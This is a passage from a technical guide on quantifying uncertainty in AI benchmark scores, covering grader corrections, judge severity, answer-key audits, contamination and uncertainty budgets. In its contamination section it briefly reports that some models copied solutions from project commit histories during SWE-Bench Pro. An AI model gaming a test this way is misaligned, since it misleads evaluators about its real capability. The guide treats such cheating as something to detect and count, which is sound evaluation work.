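With only 400 items, correcting by the rates is hardly better than ignoring the grader and reporting the human marks. Lee and colleagues compared these two options assuming unlimited automatic grades. If the two rates are equal, they must be at least about 0.85 for the corrected score to be more precise, even at the most favourable accuracy of 0.5. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena data was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

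PPI++ also gives a smaller uncertainty than the correction by rates when the grader is weak. As J falls, λ falls towards zero, and the estimate comes to depend only on the human marks. With the weakest grader in the earlier table, the uncertainty would be 0.032, compared with at least 0.232 for the correction by rates.

The main argument for the correction by rates is that it can use human labels from elsewhere. Suppose the 200 hand-marked answers came from another model, whose true accuracy was 0.50. If the grader's two rates were the same for both models, the correction would still be unbiased, but prediction-powered inference with λ = 1 would give a score about 0.03 too low. Lee and colleagues prefer the correction for this reason, since evaluators often collect labels once and reuse them. Fiedler shows that prediction-powered inference can avoid the bias only by setting λ to 1/J, which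 makes it the same as the correction by rates. In the example, the labels are a random sample of the model's own answers, so PPI++ is the better method. The example still uses the correction by rates, as in the two grader lines above, because its inputs are easy to list separately.

### When the rates differ between models

Reusing a grader's error rates from one model to correct another's score is safe only if the rates are the same for both. Suppose a second model has the same true accuracy of 0.706 but writes more persuasive wrong answers, so the grader marks only 80 percent of its wrong answers as wrong. Its raw score would be 0.729. Correcting that score with the first model's rates would give 0.740, an apparent lead of more than three points over an equally good model.

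Fiedler found this problem in real data when comparing Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Another language model judged the answers, and the answer key was used as the truth. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, with 95 percent intervals, when Mistral Large was the judge.

| | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| J for Gemma, J for Qwen | 0.40, 0.52 | 0.09, 0.38 |
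| True difference | +0.003 | +0.048 |
| Raw judge scores | −0.046 (−0.078 to −0.016) | −0.127 (−0.173 to −0.079) |
| Correction, shared rates | −0.089 (−0.156 to −0.030) | −0.330 (−0.493 to −0.194) |
| Correction, separate rates | −0.037 (−0.176 to +0.081) | −0.002 (−0.635 to +0.528) |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.009 (−0.084 to +0.059) | +0.149 (+0.059 to +0.237) |

In biology, the correction with shared rates turned a true lead of five points for Gemma into an apparent deficit of 33, with an interval far from zero. This was worse than making no correction. Separate rates removed most of the bias but left an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ gave the correct direction, but its interval did not contain the true difference.

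In the mathematics result, the 95 percent interval for the difference in J between the two models ran from −0.253 to 0.016. Because the interval includes zero, an evaluator might have decided that sharing the rates was acceptable, but the shared correction still gave a false deficit. Passing such a check is therefore weak evidence that sharing is safe, especially with few labels, although failing it is a good reason not to share rates.

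Fiedler recommends that evaluators report whether they corrected the scores, how many human labels they used, whether the models shared those labels, and both rates and J for each model, with intervals. When J is low, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than picking the estimator that gives the most favourable number.

### How much depends on the judge's severity

Many evaluations ask a judge to rate answers on a scale, and judges differ in severity. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) measured this with five language models that both answered questions and rated the answers, including their own. One of the two benchmarks was MT-Bench, which has 80 two-turn questions rated from 1 to 10. When one judge rates one answer per question, judge severity accounts for more than 94 percent of the variance in the benchmark score.

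For GPT-5.2's answers, judge severity was about 21 percent of the variance of a single rating (0.339 of 1.613). Averaging one judge's ratings over 80 questions divides every other variance component by 80 but does not reduce severity, which affects every rating alike. Severity therefore contributed a standard deviation of about 0.58 points to the mean score, and all the other sources together contributed about 0.13.

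The 94 percent describes how much a score would change with a different judge from the same panel of five. It does not measure how far the scores are from human opinion, because the study compared each judge with the panel average. If all five judges overrate long answers, the panel average does too, and the study cannot detect the bias.

One remedy is to rotate the judges through the questions so that each judge rates an equal share. The differences in severity then cancel without any extra calls. With five ratings per question, a single judge picked at random ranked a different model first than the full panel did in 51 percent of trials, compared with 20 percent under rotation. Rotation cancels only each judge's average severity, so a judge that is harsh on one type of question and lenient on another still adds noise.

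A judge's severity on other tests is also hard to use in a Type B evaluation, because it can vary between tests. Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient of the five judges on MT-Bench and one of the harshest on MindEval, a benchmark of mental health conversations. Judges favoured themselves too. For example, Qwen 2.5 7B tied for first place on MT-Bench by its own ratings but came last by the panel's.

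In the example's budget, the two measured rates already include the grader's severity, so a separate severity line would count it twice. An evaluator with several judges and no human labels can enter the spread between the judges, but this spread covers only their disagreement, not any bias they share. Generalizability theory describes how using a single judge limits reliability.

### Intervals for a single judgment

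Some recent papers use a method called conformal prediction to give intervals for individual ratings. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies it to ratings of summaries and reasoning. In its simplest form, the evaluator takes a set of answers with both human and judge scores and records the gap between the two for each answer. The evaluator then finds the gap that about 90 percent of the answers stay within, and adds and subtracts that amount around each new judge score. If the new answers are like the old ones, the interval contains the human score at least 90 percent of the time, whatever the distribution of the errors.

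The intervals are often wide. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, one of the better methods that Sheng and colleagues tested gave intervals averaging 0.69 points for the factual consistency of summaries and 1.97 for their relevance, on a scale from 1 to 5. In *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) computed intervals for judges that rate answers about images. The intervals for one judge, LLaVA-Critic-7B, averaged 3.05 points out of a possible 4.

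These conformal intervals should not go into the budget of an average score. If the errors were independent and roughly normal, a 90 percent interval 3.05 points wide would mean a standard deviation of about 0.93 for one rating and only 0.046 for the average of 400. But that judge's raw ratings were on average 0.38 points above the human ones, and averaging more ratings would not reduce that bias. An average score needs a correction for the average bias and a standard uncertainty for the correction. Conformal intervals are useful for deciding which individual answers a person should check.

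### When the human labels disagree

Lee and colleagues treat human marking as the truth and assume that markers agree or resolve their disagreements by a fixed procedure. If they do neither, the effect on the score depends on why they disagree.

Some disagreements are slips. Suppose that each marker mislabels 5 percent of answers at random, in both directions. The measured rates of the same grader would fall from 0.95 and 0.90 to about 0.93 and 0.80, because some of its correct verdicts would conflict with wrong labels. The corrected score would then be 0.685, which is the proportion of answers that such markers would accept and is 0.021 below the true accuracy. Prediction-powered inference would have the same bias because it uses the same labels.

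Marking the sample twice can reveal the markers' own errors. Two independent markers who each err 5 percent of the time will disagree on 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5 percent of answers, which is 19 out of 200. The evaluator can work back from that figure to the 5 percent error rate and apply the same correction formula to the markers, which moves 0.685 back to 0.706. Alternatively, a third person could settle the 19 disputed answers. Neither approach finds mistakes that both markers make, for instance when they rely on the same wrong answer key.

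Other disagreements are about what counts as a good answer, and more careful marking won't resolve them. The definition of the measurand then has to specify whose judgment counts. If it is the majority view of three named experts, their disagreement is part of the definition and adds no uncertainty. If it is the average view of competent experts, the three are a sample, much like the prompt wordings. Suppose they mark the same 200 answers and accept 144, 140 and 130. The proportions are 0.72, 0.70 and 0.65, with a standard deviation of 0.036, so the average of the three has a standard uncertainty of 0.036/√3, or 0.021. The budget then needs a third line for grader error, equal to 0.021, and having the same three experts mark more answers would hardly reduce it. With only three experts, the 0.036 itself has a relative uncertainty of about 52 percent.

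The number of annotators can also affect how good a judge appears. Kumar and colleagues found that the same judge and method gave intervals 4.5 times narrower on a captioning benchmark, where each score combined several people's ratings, than on a broader benchmark with one annotator per answer. The two benchmarks also differed in difficulty, so the result doesn't show how much of the narrowing came from better labels.

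## Estimating uncertainty without repeated trials

The harness row of the example's uncertainty budget is still empty because the evaluator tried only one harness. Suppose the provider has since withdrawn the model, so nobody can run it with another harness. Other tests cannot be repeated because one pass of an agent benchmark uses up the testing budget, or because the benchmark's owner keeps the items private and releases only a total score. In these cases the evaluator needs a Type B evaluation, which JCGM describes as scientific judgement using all the available information.

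### From evidence to a standard deviation

The evaluator starts by collecting anything that indicates how large the effect could be. For an AI score, this could include results from older models, an engineer's knowledge of what a harness changes, the developer's documentation, a grader's validation report and published audits of the benchmark's items.

This evidence usually supports a statement of the form "within ±a". The evaluator converts a to a standard deviation, and the conversion depends on what the statement means.

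| Meaning of ±a | Distribution | Standard uncertainty | For a = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm limits, no reason to favour any value inside them | Rectangular | a/√3 | 0.0173 |
| Firm limits, values near the middle more likely | Triangular | a/√6 | 0.0122 |
| A 95 percent interval | Normal | a/1.96 | 0.0153 |
| A 99 percent interval | Normal | a/2.58 | 0.0116 |
| An even chance of being inside | Normal | 1.48 × a | 0.0444 |

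If a source quotes its uncertainty as a multiple of a standard deviation, the evaluator divides by the multiple to get the standard uncertainty. In one of JCGM's examples, a certificate gives the uncertainty of a one-kilogram mass as 240 µg "at the three standard deviation level", so the standard uncertainty is 80 µg.

Choosing a rectangular instead of a triangular distribution changes the standard uncertainty by a factor of 1.4. Misunderstanding what ±a means can matter more. An engineer who says that the harness could shift the score by three points either way may mean that the shift never exceeds three points, or that it stays within three points about half the time. The standard uncertainties for these two readings differ by a factor of 2.6, so it is worth asking which one the engineer means.

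Firm limits don't have to be known exactly. According to JCGM, if the half-width is uncertain by up to 30 percent either way, the standard uncertainty rises by less than 5 percent.

Sometimes the best estimate is not in the middle of the limits. JCGM's example is a handbook that gives the expansion coefficient of copper as 16.52 millionths per degree, with a smallest possible value of 16.40 and a largest of 16.92. Without more information, the simplest approximation is the variance of a rectangular distribution over the full width, from the lower limit a₋ to the upper limit a₊:

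u² = (a₊ − a₋)² / 12

This gives a standard uncertainty of 0.15. JCGM adds that it may be appropriate to correct the estimate to the midpoint, here 16.66, so that the bounds are symmetric about it.

### The harness line

Suppose the 400 items are plain questions that need no tools. The evaluator finds a published comparison of four older models on similar questions, which reports only that every harness's score was within 0.025 of its model's average over harnesses. Because the comparison covers only four models, the evaluator rounds the limit up to 0.03. The evaluator has no reason to favour any value within ±0.03, so uses a rectangular distribution. The limits apply to raw scores, so the sensitivity coefficient is 1.18, from the grader correction.

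| Source | Evaluation | u(xᵢ) | cᵢ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness differences | Type B, limits ±0.03, rectangular | 0.0173 | 1.18 | 0.0204 |

These limits would be much too narrow for an agent benchmark. The median gap of 15.6 points between the best and worst harness on the SWE-bench leaderboard would suggest limits of about ±0.08 and a standard uncertainty of 0.045, more than twice the value in any other row. In that case it would be better to restrict the claim to one named harness.

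The published comparison could also lead the evaluator to count an effect twice. JCGM allows a Type B component only to the extent that the effect does not already contribute to the observed scatter. In the example, all the teams used the same prompt, so the evaluator keeps separate rows for harness and wording. If each team had written its own prompt, the differences between harnesses would include differences in wording. One joint row would then be safer, because the wording row (0.018) is larger than the harness row (0.0173), and wording alone could explain the differences.

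### Errors in the answer key

People marked 200 answers to check the grader. If they worked out the correct answers themselves, the grader's error rates already include mistakes in the answer key. The example assumes that they did, so its budget has no answer-key row. If they had copied the key, its mistakes would not show up in the data, and the evaluator would have to add a row and rely on someone else's audit to estimate it.

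Several benchmark makers and users have published such audits, but the error rates they report are easy to misuse. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 of the benchmark's 500 software repair tasks. At least six engineers checked each task, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4 percent of the reviewed tasks had material flaws in the tests or the description. Some tests required a function name that was missing from the task description.

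The 138 tasks were not a random sample, because OpenAI chose those that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Applying the 59.4 percent flaw rate to the whole benchmark would imply 297 flawed tasks, including 215 of the 362 that o3 solved consistently. The audit directly supports only the claim that at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16.4 percent, are flawed, since the other 362 were not reviewed.

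Audits that check only failed items overestimate the share of items with a wrong key, because a wrong key causes failures. Suppose 40 of 400 items have a wrong key, and a strong model fails all 40 but answers 280 of the other 360 correctly. It fails 120 items, so an auditor who checks only those will find that a third have a wrong key, although the true rate is a tenth.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a later audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark the company had recommended as a replacement. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Software agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4 percent of the benchmark), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1 percent). OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The two reviews differ by almost seven percentage points,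 which gives some idea of the uncertainty in such a rate, before allowing for flaws the filter missed.

Knowing the exact rate of broken tasks is not enough to correct a score, because overly strict tests lower scores and tests that check too little raise them. Human reviewers chose the second fault as the main one in 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks. The best model had passed 80.3 percent of all tasks, so if at least 27.4 percent were broken, it must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 7.7 percent of the benchmark. To correct the score, the evaluator also needs to know how often the model passed broken tasks and how often it should have.

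A random sample avoids the selection problem, but reviewers can still miss errors. In *FrontierMath*, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) announced a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems and reported that second reviews of a random subsample had found errors in about one problem in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The following month, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* announced that 135 problems had been corrected and 12 removed, or 42 percent of the original 350.

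Some of the increase may come from problems added after 2024 and from a broader definition of an error. But an uncertainty calculated from the 2024 sample would have covered only the effect of which problems the reviewers happened to draw, and errors the reviewers missed were probably the larger issue. Scores rose after the correction and rankings stayed broadly similar, according to the aggregator Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The rise in scores is what one would expect if most of the errors had caused correct answers to be marked wrong.

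An evaluator could turn an audit of failures into a budget entry by estimating how many wrong keys it missed. For the 400 items with 40 known wrong keys, the evaluator might allow for up to eight more among the 280 items that the strong model passed. Assuming that the evaluated model's answers never match a wrong key, it should have received credit for 0 to 48 more items, which would add between 0 and 0.12 to its score. The midpoint gives a correction of +0.06. Both extremes are unlikely, so a triangular distribution is reasonable, with a standard uncertainty of 0.06/√6, or 0.024.

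This component is larger than the uncertainty from item selection. JCGM considers it prudent to get more data when such a component matters. Here, an expert could re-mark the model's answers to the 40 known items, leaving only the eight suspected items uncertain. The limits of 0 to 0.02 for those eight give a standard uncertainty of about 0.006.

### Contamination as a one-sided effect

Contamination, the presence of test items in a model's training data, gives the model an unfair advantage on those items. Repeated runs can't reveal this effect because the same items are contaminated every time. The effect is also one-sided, since training on an answer rarely lowers a score.

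OpenAI found contamination on SWE-bench Verified in models from three developers. It used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task for up to 15 turns, varying the approach to draw out details they could know only from training. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. In separate tests, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks (6.2 percent of the benchmark) that OpenAI had considered almost impossible.

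Suppose similar questioning shows that the model in the example can recite 20 of the 400 items. The correction then lies between −0.05, if memory accounts for all 20 passes, and zero, if the model would have solved them all anyway. If it would have passed 70 percent of them without having memorized them, which is its average pass rate, the correction is −0.05 × 0.3, or −0.015. Because this best estimate is not midway between the limits, the formula for the asymmetric case applies, and the standard uncertainty is 0.05/√12, or 0.014.

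The evaluator could instead set the correction to the midpoint, −0.025, with the same standard uncertainty. I would keep −0.015 here because, unlike the midpoint, it has a supporting argument.

 

A correction of zero would be the worst choice, since it would leave a known bias in the score.

The limits depend on the questioning, which can miss items that the model partly remembers. A set of held-back items gives better evidence. Epoch AI has one for FrontierMath. OpenAI paid for 300 of the benchmark's problems and has access to most of the solutions. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, it does not have the solutions to 50 randomly chosen problems, so an evaluator can compare a model's score on those with its score on the rest. But with a score near 0.7, the standard uncertainty from having only 50 problems is about 0.065, so the comparison would detect only a large effect.

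Contamination and faulty tests can offset each other. One SWE-bench Verified task has tests that require a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description does not clearly specify. GPT-5.2 had memorized the parameter from the software's release notes, which helped it pass tests that would have rejected many correct solutions. Separate corrections for the two effects therefore cannot simply be added together.

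Models can also find answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro after some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. This effect is one-sided too, but it is visible in the transcripts, so reviewers can count the cases instead of setting limits on its size. The example's items were written after the model's training data ended, and reviewers found no cheating, so its budget needs no row for either effect.

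### Whether Type B numbers are only opinion

A statistician may reasonably ask why anyone should trust the 0.0173 in the harness row, which depends on one evaluator's view that ±0.03 was wide enough. JCGM's reply is that a standard deviation from ten observations is itself uncertain by 24 percent, and that judgement is a skill people can learn with practice. (Whether a degree of belief counts as a probability at all is a separate dispute.)

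This reply deals with precision but not bias. A standard deviation from ten observations can easily be too large or too small, but people who judge their own uncertainty tend to underestimate it. *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986) examined historical measurements and recommended values, and found that physicists had consistently underestimated their errors. According to a summary on the blog Overcoming Bias, 7 percent of 306 estimates of particle properties fell outside their 98 percent intervals, when only 2 percent should have. In seven smaller sets of estimates, the proportion ranged from 7 to 57 percent, with a median of 14.

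If the errors were normally distributed, a rate of 14 percent would mean the stated uncertainties were too small by a factor of about 1.6. The same factor would raise the harness contribution in the example from 0.020 to 0.032.

Some of these failures came from values the physicists had taken from elsewhere. Henrion and Fischhoff's 2002 reprint describes Robert Millikan's 1912 measurement of the electron's charge, which was off by 0.6 percent, or three standard deviations, because he used a faulty figure for the viscosity of air. An evaluator who borrows a grader's error rate from another study takes a similar risk.

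Bailey (2016) made a much larger comparison in *Not Normal*, using 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. He paired measurements of the same quantity and divided each difference by the pair's combined standard uncertainty.

| Measurements | Pairs differing by more than 2 standard uncertainties | By more than 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected if normal | 4.6% | 0.00006% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% |
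| Medical research | 18% | 2.0% |
| Physical constants | 22% | 7.8% |
| Key comparisons between national laboratories | 23% | 6.2% |
| All comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% |

These figures include uncertainties of both types, so they don't show that judgement is worse than statistics. In several fields the typical disagreement was about the expected size but a minority of results were far off, so the figures don't show that every uncertainty was too small either. Bailey attributes the outlying results to mistakes and unanticipated effects. At the LEP particle collider, for example, electric current leaking from nearby railway lines disturbed the magnets for years before physicists noticed. Widening the limits on known sources is a poor remedy for this, because the budget doesn't include effects that nobody anticipated.

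Leaving out every Type B component would be worse. Youden observed in *Systematic errors in physical constants* that two laboratories' measurements of the same constant almost always differed by a large multiple of their calculated errors. The calculations were objective and often based on repeated observations under carefully controlled conditions, but they left out whatever differed between the laboratories. In the example, an evaluator who rejects the ±0.03 as opinion and leaves the harness row blank is in effect assuming that the harness has no influence, which is less plausible than the ±0.03.

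Practice seems to help in some fields. Bailey looked separately at the six national laboratories that had reported the most results on physical standards such as length and mass. His fitted curve implies that about 5 percent of their pairs of results differ by more than two standard uncertainties, almost exactly as expected. For the same laboratories' chemical analyses, such as mercury in salmon, the curve implies about 28 percent. At best, AI evaluators are probably closer to the second case, since they have little experience setting these limits and no reference values to check them against.

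Evaluators could widen every limit for safety. Grégis (2018), in *Assessing accuracy in measurement*, describes choosing values for the physical constants as a dilemma between safety and precision, and the same dilemma applies here. Inflated uncertainties make real differences between models look like noise, and the inflation is likely to go unnoticed because the intervals almost always contain the true value.

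Changing how the evaluator asks for the limits may work better. *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment* describes excessive confidence that one knows the truth as the most durable form of overconfidence, so a general warning to be careful is unlikely to be enough. A commenter on the statistics blog post *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025) doubts that any mathematical fix will work consistently but thinks psychological techniques might help a lot. One study listed in the discussion tries to reduce overconfidence by having people evaluate an interval instead of producing one.

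The evaluator could show colleagues the ±0.03 limits and ask each of them how likely the harness effect is to fall outside them. If they typically answer 20 percent, the limits are not firm. Treating ±0.03 as an 80 percent interval of a normal distribution gives a standard uncertainty of 0.03/1.28 = 0.023, instead of 0.0173.

### Documenting a Type B entry

Others can challenge a Type B figure only if they can see how the evaluator arrived at it. The harness entry in the example might look like this.

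| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Quantity | δ_H, the average score over reasonable harnesses minus the score with the harness used, before the grader correction |
| Reason for Type B | The provider withdrew the model before a second harness was available |
| Evidence | Published comparison of four older models on similar questions; no harness more than 0.025 from the model's average |
| Limits | ±0.03, rounded up because the evidence covers only four models |
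| Distribution | Rectangular; no reason to favour any value |
| Standard uncertainty | 0.03/√3 = 0.0173 |
| Overlap with other rows | None known; all the harnesses in the comparison used the same prompt |
| Who and when | Two engineers, working separately, before seeing the model's score |
| Effect of doubling the limits | Contribution rises from 0.020 to 0.041 |

The evidence and limits belong in separate fields because a critic may accept the evidence but dispute the limits. For example, a critic might agree that the four older models varied by at most 0.025 but argue that newer models depend more on how a harness handles their earlier reasoning. The critic can then propose other limits and recalculate the total without running new evaluations.

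Setting the limits before seeing the score prevents the evaluator from choosing them to make a result look significant. The last field shows whether the limits are worth disputing. Doubling the harness limits would make harness choice the largest contribution in the budget, so a better comparison of harnesses would be worthwhile. If doubling a limit barely changes the total uncertainty, a rough guess is good enough.

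## Combining the components into one uncertainty

Every line of the example's budget now has a standard uncertainty. The evaluator combines these uncertainties by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, a rule that JCGM calls the law of propagation of uncertainty. The derivation shows when the rule holds.

### Deriving the law

Suppose the result is y = f(x₁, x₂, … x_N), and each input xᵢ differs from its expected value by a small deviation εᵢ. Close to the expected values, a smooth function is almost a straight line in each input. The deviation of the result is therefore roughly a weighted sum, which mathematicians call a first-order Taylor expansion:

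ε_y ≈ c₁ε₁ + c₂ε₂ + … + c_Nε_N

The weights are the sensitivity coefficients, cᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ. With only two inputs, squaring both sides gives:

ε_y² ≈ c₁²ε₁² + c₂²ε₂² + 2c₁c₂ε₁ε₂

Now average over all the values that the deviations could take. The average of ε₁² is the variance u²(x₁). The average of ε₁ε₂ is the covariance of the two inputs, which is positive if they tend to err in the same direction and zero if they are independent. For independent inputs only the squares remain, which is equation 10 of the GUM:

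u_c²(y) = c₁²u²(x₁) + c₂²u²(x₂) + … + c_N²u²(x_N)

For correlated inputs, each pair adds a term. Dividing the covariance by the two standard uncertainties gives the correlation coefficient r, which runs from −1 to +1, and equation 13 becomes:

u_c²(y) = Σ cᵢ²u²(xᵢ) + 2 Σ cᵢcⱼu(xᵢ)u(xⱼ)r(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The second sum counts each pair once.

The derivation requires standard deviations but not normal distributions or repeated observations, so Type A and Type B entries can go into the same sum. JCGM warns that combining 95 percent intervals this way produces a 95 percent interval only if every input is normal, and that putting a maximum error bound into the formula gives a result with no clear meaning.

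The grader correction involves a division, so the straight-line approximation could fail. JCGM describes a numerical check that raises and lowers one input by its standard uncertainty and takes half the difference between the two results. When the grader's true-positive rate goes from 0.932 to 0.968, the corrected score falls from 0.722 to 0.691. Half the difference is 0.0153, the same as the contribution from the partial derivative, so the approximation is good enough here. Weak graders and scores near 0 or 1 need Monte Carlo propagation instead.

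### When components are correlated

Two inputs are correlated when their estimates depend on the same uncertain quantity. JCGM gives the example of a laboratory that calibrates ten 1,000-ohm resistors against one standard resistor, whose standard uncertainty is 0.1 ohm, and then connects the ten in series. If the standard is off, all ten values are off in the same direction, so the uncertainty of the total resistance is 10 × 0.1 = 1 ohm. The formula for independent inputs would wrongly give 0.32 ohm.

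An evaluator can easily do the same with a grader. Suppose someone averages the scores from ten tests of 400 items each, all corrected with the grader's two error rates from the same 200 hand-marked answers. Leaving out prompt and harness, each score has an uncertainty of 0.0235 from items and runs and 0.0203 from the grader. Treating the ten scores as independent gives an uncertainty of 0.010 for the average. But the scores share the grader error, so only the item and run errors average out, and the correct figure is 0.022 if the model does about equally well on all ten tests.

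The usual remedy is to make the shared quantity a separate input. For the ten tests, that means writing one equation for the average in which the true-positive and true-negative rates each appear once. The example's budget already does this for a single score. The original model had one grader correction, δ_G, whose size depends on the raw score, so it was correlated with the item and run errors. Replacing δ_G with the two rates removed that correlation.

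Correlation between prompt and harness is harder to remove. The example assumes that the two have different authors. If the harness's developers also wrote the prompt and tuned both on similar questions, both choices probably favour the model, and the best estimates of the corrections would no longer be zero. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two corrections, the example's combined uncertainty would rise from 0.043 to 0.048, and with a correlation of 1, to 0.052. JCGM recommends varying the correlated inputs to measure the covariance, or using judgement if that isn't feasible. Here, that could mean trying several wordings in each of several harnesses.

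One correlation remains in the example. The 200 hand-marked answers are among the 2,000 behind the raw score, so some of the grader's chance errors affect both the raw score and the correction. Their effects partly cancel. If the grader passes unusually many correct answers in the sample, the raw score is too high, but so is the estimated true-positive rate, which lowers the corrected score. If the grader's mistakes are independent from one attempt to the next, allowing for this correlation lowers the combined uncertainty from 0.043 to 0.042. The uncertainty would fall further if the grader repeated the same mistake on every attempt at an item, but the evaluator hasn't measured whether it does. JCGM allows a covariance to be treated as zero when there is too little information to evaluate it, and doing so here makes the stated uncertainty slightly too large.

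### The completed budget

The item and run lines share one row because the scatter of the 400 item averages already includes the run noise. The grader correction gives the first three rows a coefficient of 1/0.85, or about 1.18.

| Source | Evaluation | u(xᵢ) | cᵢ | Contribution | Degrees of freedom | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items and runs | Type A, 400 item averages | 0.0200 | 1.18 | 0.0235 | 399 | 30% |
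| Prompt wording | Type A, six wordings | 0.018 | 1.18 | 0.0212 | 5 | 24% |
| Harness | Type B, limits ±0.03 | 0.0173 | 1.18 | 0.0204 | ∞ | 23% |
| Grader's true-positive rate | Type A, 140 answers | 0.0184 | −0.83 | 0.0153 | 139 | 13% |
| Grader's true-negative rate | Type A, 60 answers | 0.0387 | 0.35 | 0.0134 | 59 | 10% |
| **Combined standard uncertainty** | | | | **0.043** | **80** | **100%** |
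| **Expanded uncertainty (k = 2)** | | | | **0.086** | | |

The result is 0.706 ± 0.086, so the model's accuracy plausibly lies between 0.62 and 0.79. An evaluator who had considered only items and runs would have reported 0.700 ± 0.040, an interval less than half as wide.

The last column shows each squared contribution divided by the sum of the squares. No source dominates, and the grader's two lines together are as large as the harness line.

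### Degrees of freedom and the choice of k

A coverage factor of 2 gives about 95 percent confidence only if the combined uncertainty is itself reasonably well known. Some of its components might not be, since the prompt line depends on just six wordings. The Welch-Satterthwaite formula estimates how many degrees of freedom the total has, from those of its components:

ν_eff = u_c⁴ / (u₁⁴/ν₁ + u₂⁴/ν₂ + … + u_N⁴/ν_N)

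Here uᵢ is the standard uncertainty of component i multiplied by its sensitivity coefficient, and νᵢ is its degrees of freedom. The harness component has infinitely many degrees of freedom in the table because its limits of ±0.03 are treated as exact, so it adds nothing to the denominator. The result is about 80 effective degrees of freedom, which gives a coverage factor of 1.99 for a 95 percent interval, so k = 2 is fine.

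The prompt line contributes only 24 percent of the variance but makes up 96 percent of the denominator. A component with few degrees of freedom can have this effect in physical measurements too. In the GUM's example of calibrating a 50 mm length gauge, the temperature difference between two gauges contributes about a quarter of the variance but has two degrees of freedom, which is largely why the total has only 16.

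It is generous to treat the harness limits as exact, given that they come from one comparison of four older models. JCGM has a formula for turning doubt about a Type B figure into degrees of freedom:

ν ≈ ½ × (relative uncertainty of u)⁻²

If the evaluator thinks the harness uncertainty of 0.0173 could be off by 25 percent, that component has 8 degrees of freedom and the combined uncertainty has about 52. If it could be off by 50 percent, those figures fall to 2 and 26, the coverage factor becomes 2.06, and the expanded uncertainty rises from 0.086 to 0.088. The change is small because several components of similar size contribute to the total. If the prompt component were the only one, the coverage factor would be 2.57.

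### A narrower claim

Now suppose that the evaluator claims only that the model has a certain accuracy on these 400 items, with this prompt and this harness. The items, prompt wording and harness become stated conditions, so the measurement model no longer includes corrections for them. Only run noise and the two grader lines remain in the uncertainty budget.

| Source | Broad claim | Narrow claim |
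|---|---|---|
| Items | 0.0226 | Fixed |
| Runs | 0.0066 | 0.0066 |
| Prompt wording | 0.0212 | Fixed |
| Harness | 0.0204 | Fixed |
| Grader's true-positive rate | 0.0153 | 0.0153 |
| Grader's true-negative rate | 0.0134 | 0.0134 |
| **Combined standard uncertainty** | **0.043** | **0.021** |
| **Expanded uncertainty (k = 2)** | **0.086** | **0.043** |

The score is 0.706 in both cases, but the uncertainty is about half as large for the narrow claim. A developer who wants to know how often the model gets these particular questions right should use 0.021. A customer who will ask different questions, with different wording and software, needs 0.043. It would be a mistake to publish the smaller figure with a claim about the model's general ability.

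The narrow claim, which covers the grader but not the choice of items, gives ± 0.043. The calculation from items and runs alone gave ± 0.040. Both round to ± 0.04, so a reader can't tell from the width alone which claim an interval belongs to.

### Which component to reduce first

Because the contributions add as squares, eliminating the largest row would reduce the combined uncertainty only from 0.043 to 0.036. It is usually best to start with the easiest change that affects a large row. The table shows the effect of five possible changes, each made alone. The provider has withdrawn the model, so changes that need new answers from the model can only help in planning the next evaluation.

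| Change | Needs new answers from the model | Combined uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Report the mean of the six wordings already tried | No | 0.038 |
| Limit the claim to the harness used | No | 0.038 |
| Mark 400 answers by hand instead of 200 | No | 0.040 |
| Write 400 more items | Yes | 0.039 |
| Run each item 50 times instead of 5 | Yes | 0.042 |

Reporting the mean of the six wordings requires no new data, provided that the grader has the same error rates on all of them. Limiting the claim to one harness also requires no new data, but it only narrows the claim, and the evaluator learns nothing about harnesses. Doing both reduces the uncertainty to 0.032.

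For the narrow claim, the grader lines make up about 90 percent of the variance, so hand marking should come first.

Each component's share of the variance on one benchmark is a poor guide to its share on another. Messing found that on a sample of AILuminate, a safety benchmark, the choice of judge contributed 43.8 percent of the variance of the average score, and differences between judges on particular items contributed another 16.7 percent. Prompt wording contributed less than half a percent. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49 percent at nine times the cost. Adding two more prompts and eight repetitions cut it by only 5 percent more, at 120 times the original cost.

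*Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) reports the opposite. The variance from sampling new responses was 1.6 to 3.1 times the variance from its panel of judges, so the benchmark kept the panel fixed and sampled more responses instead. But these figures describe only variation between repeated runs.

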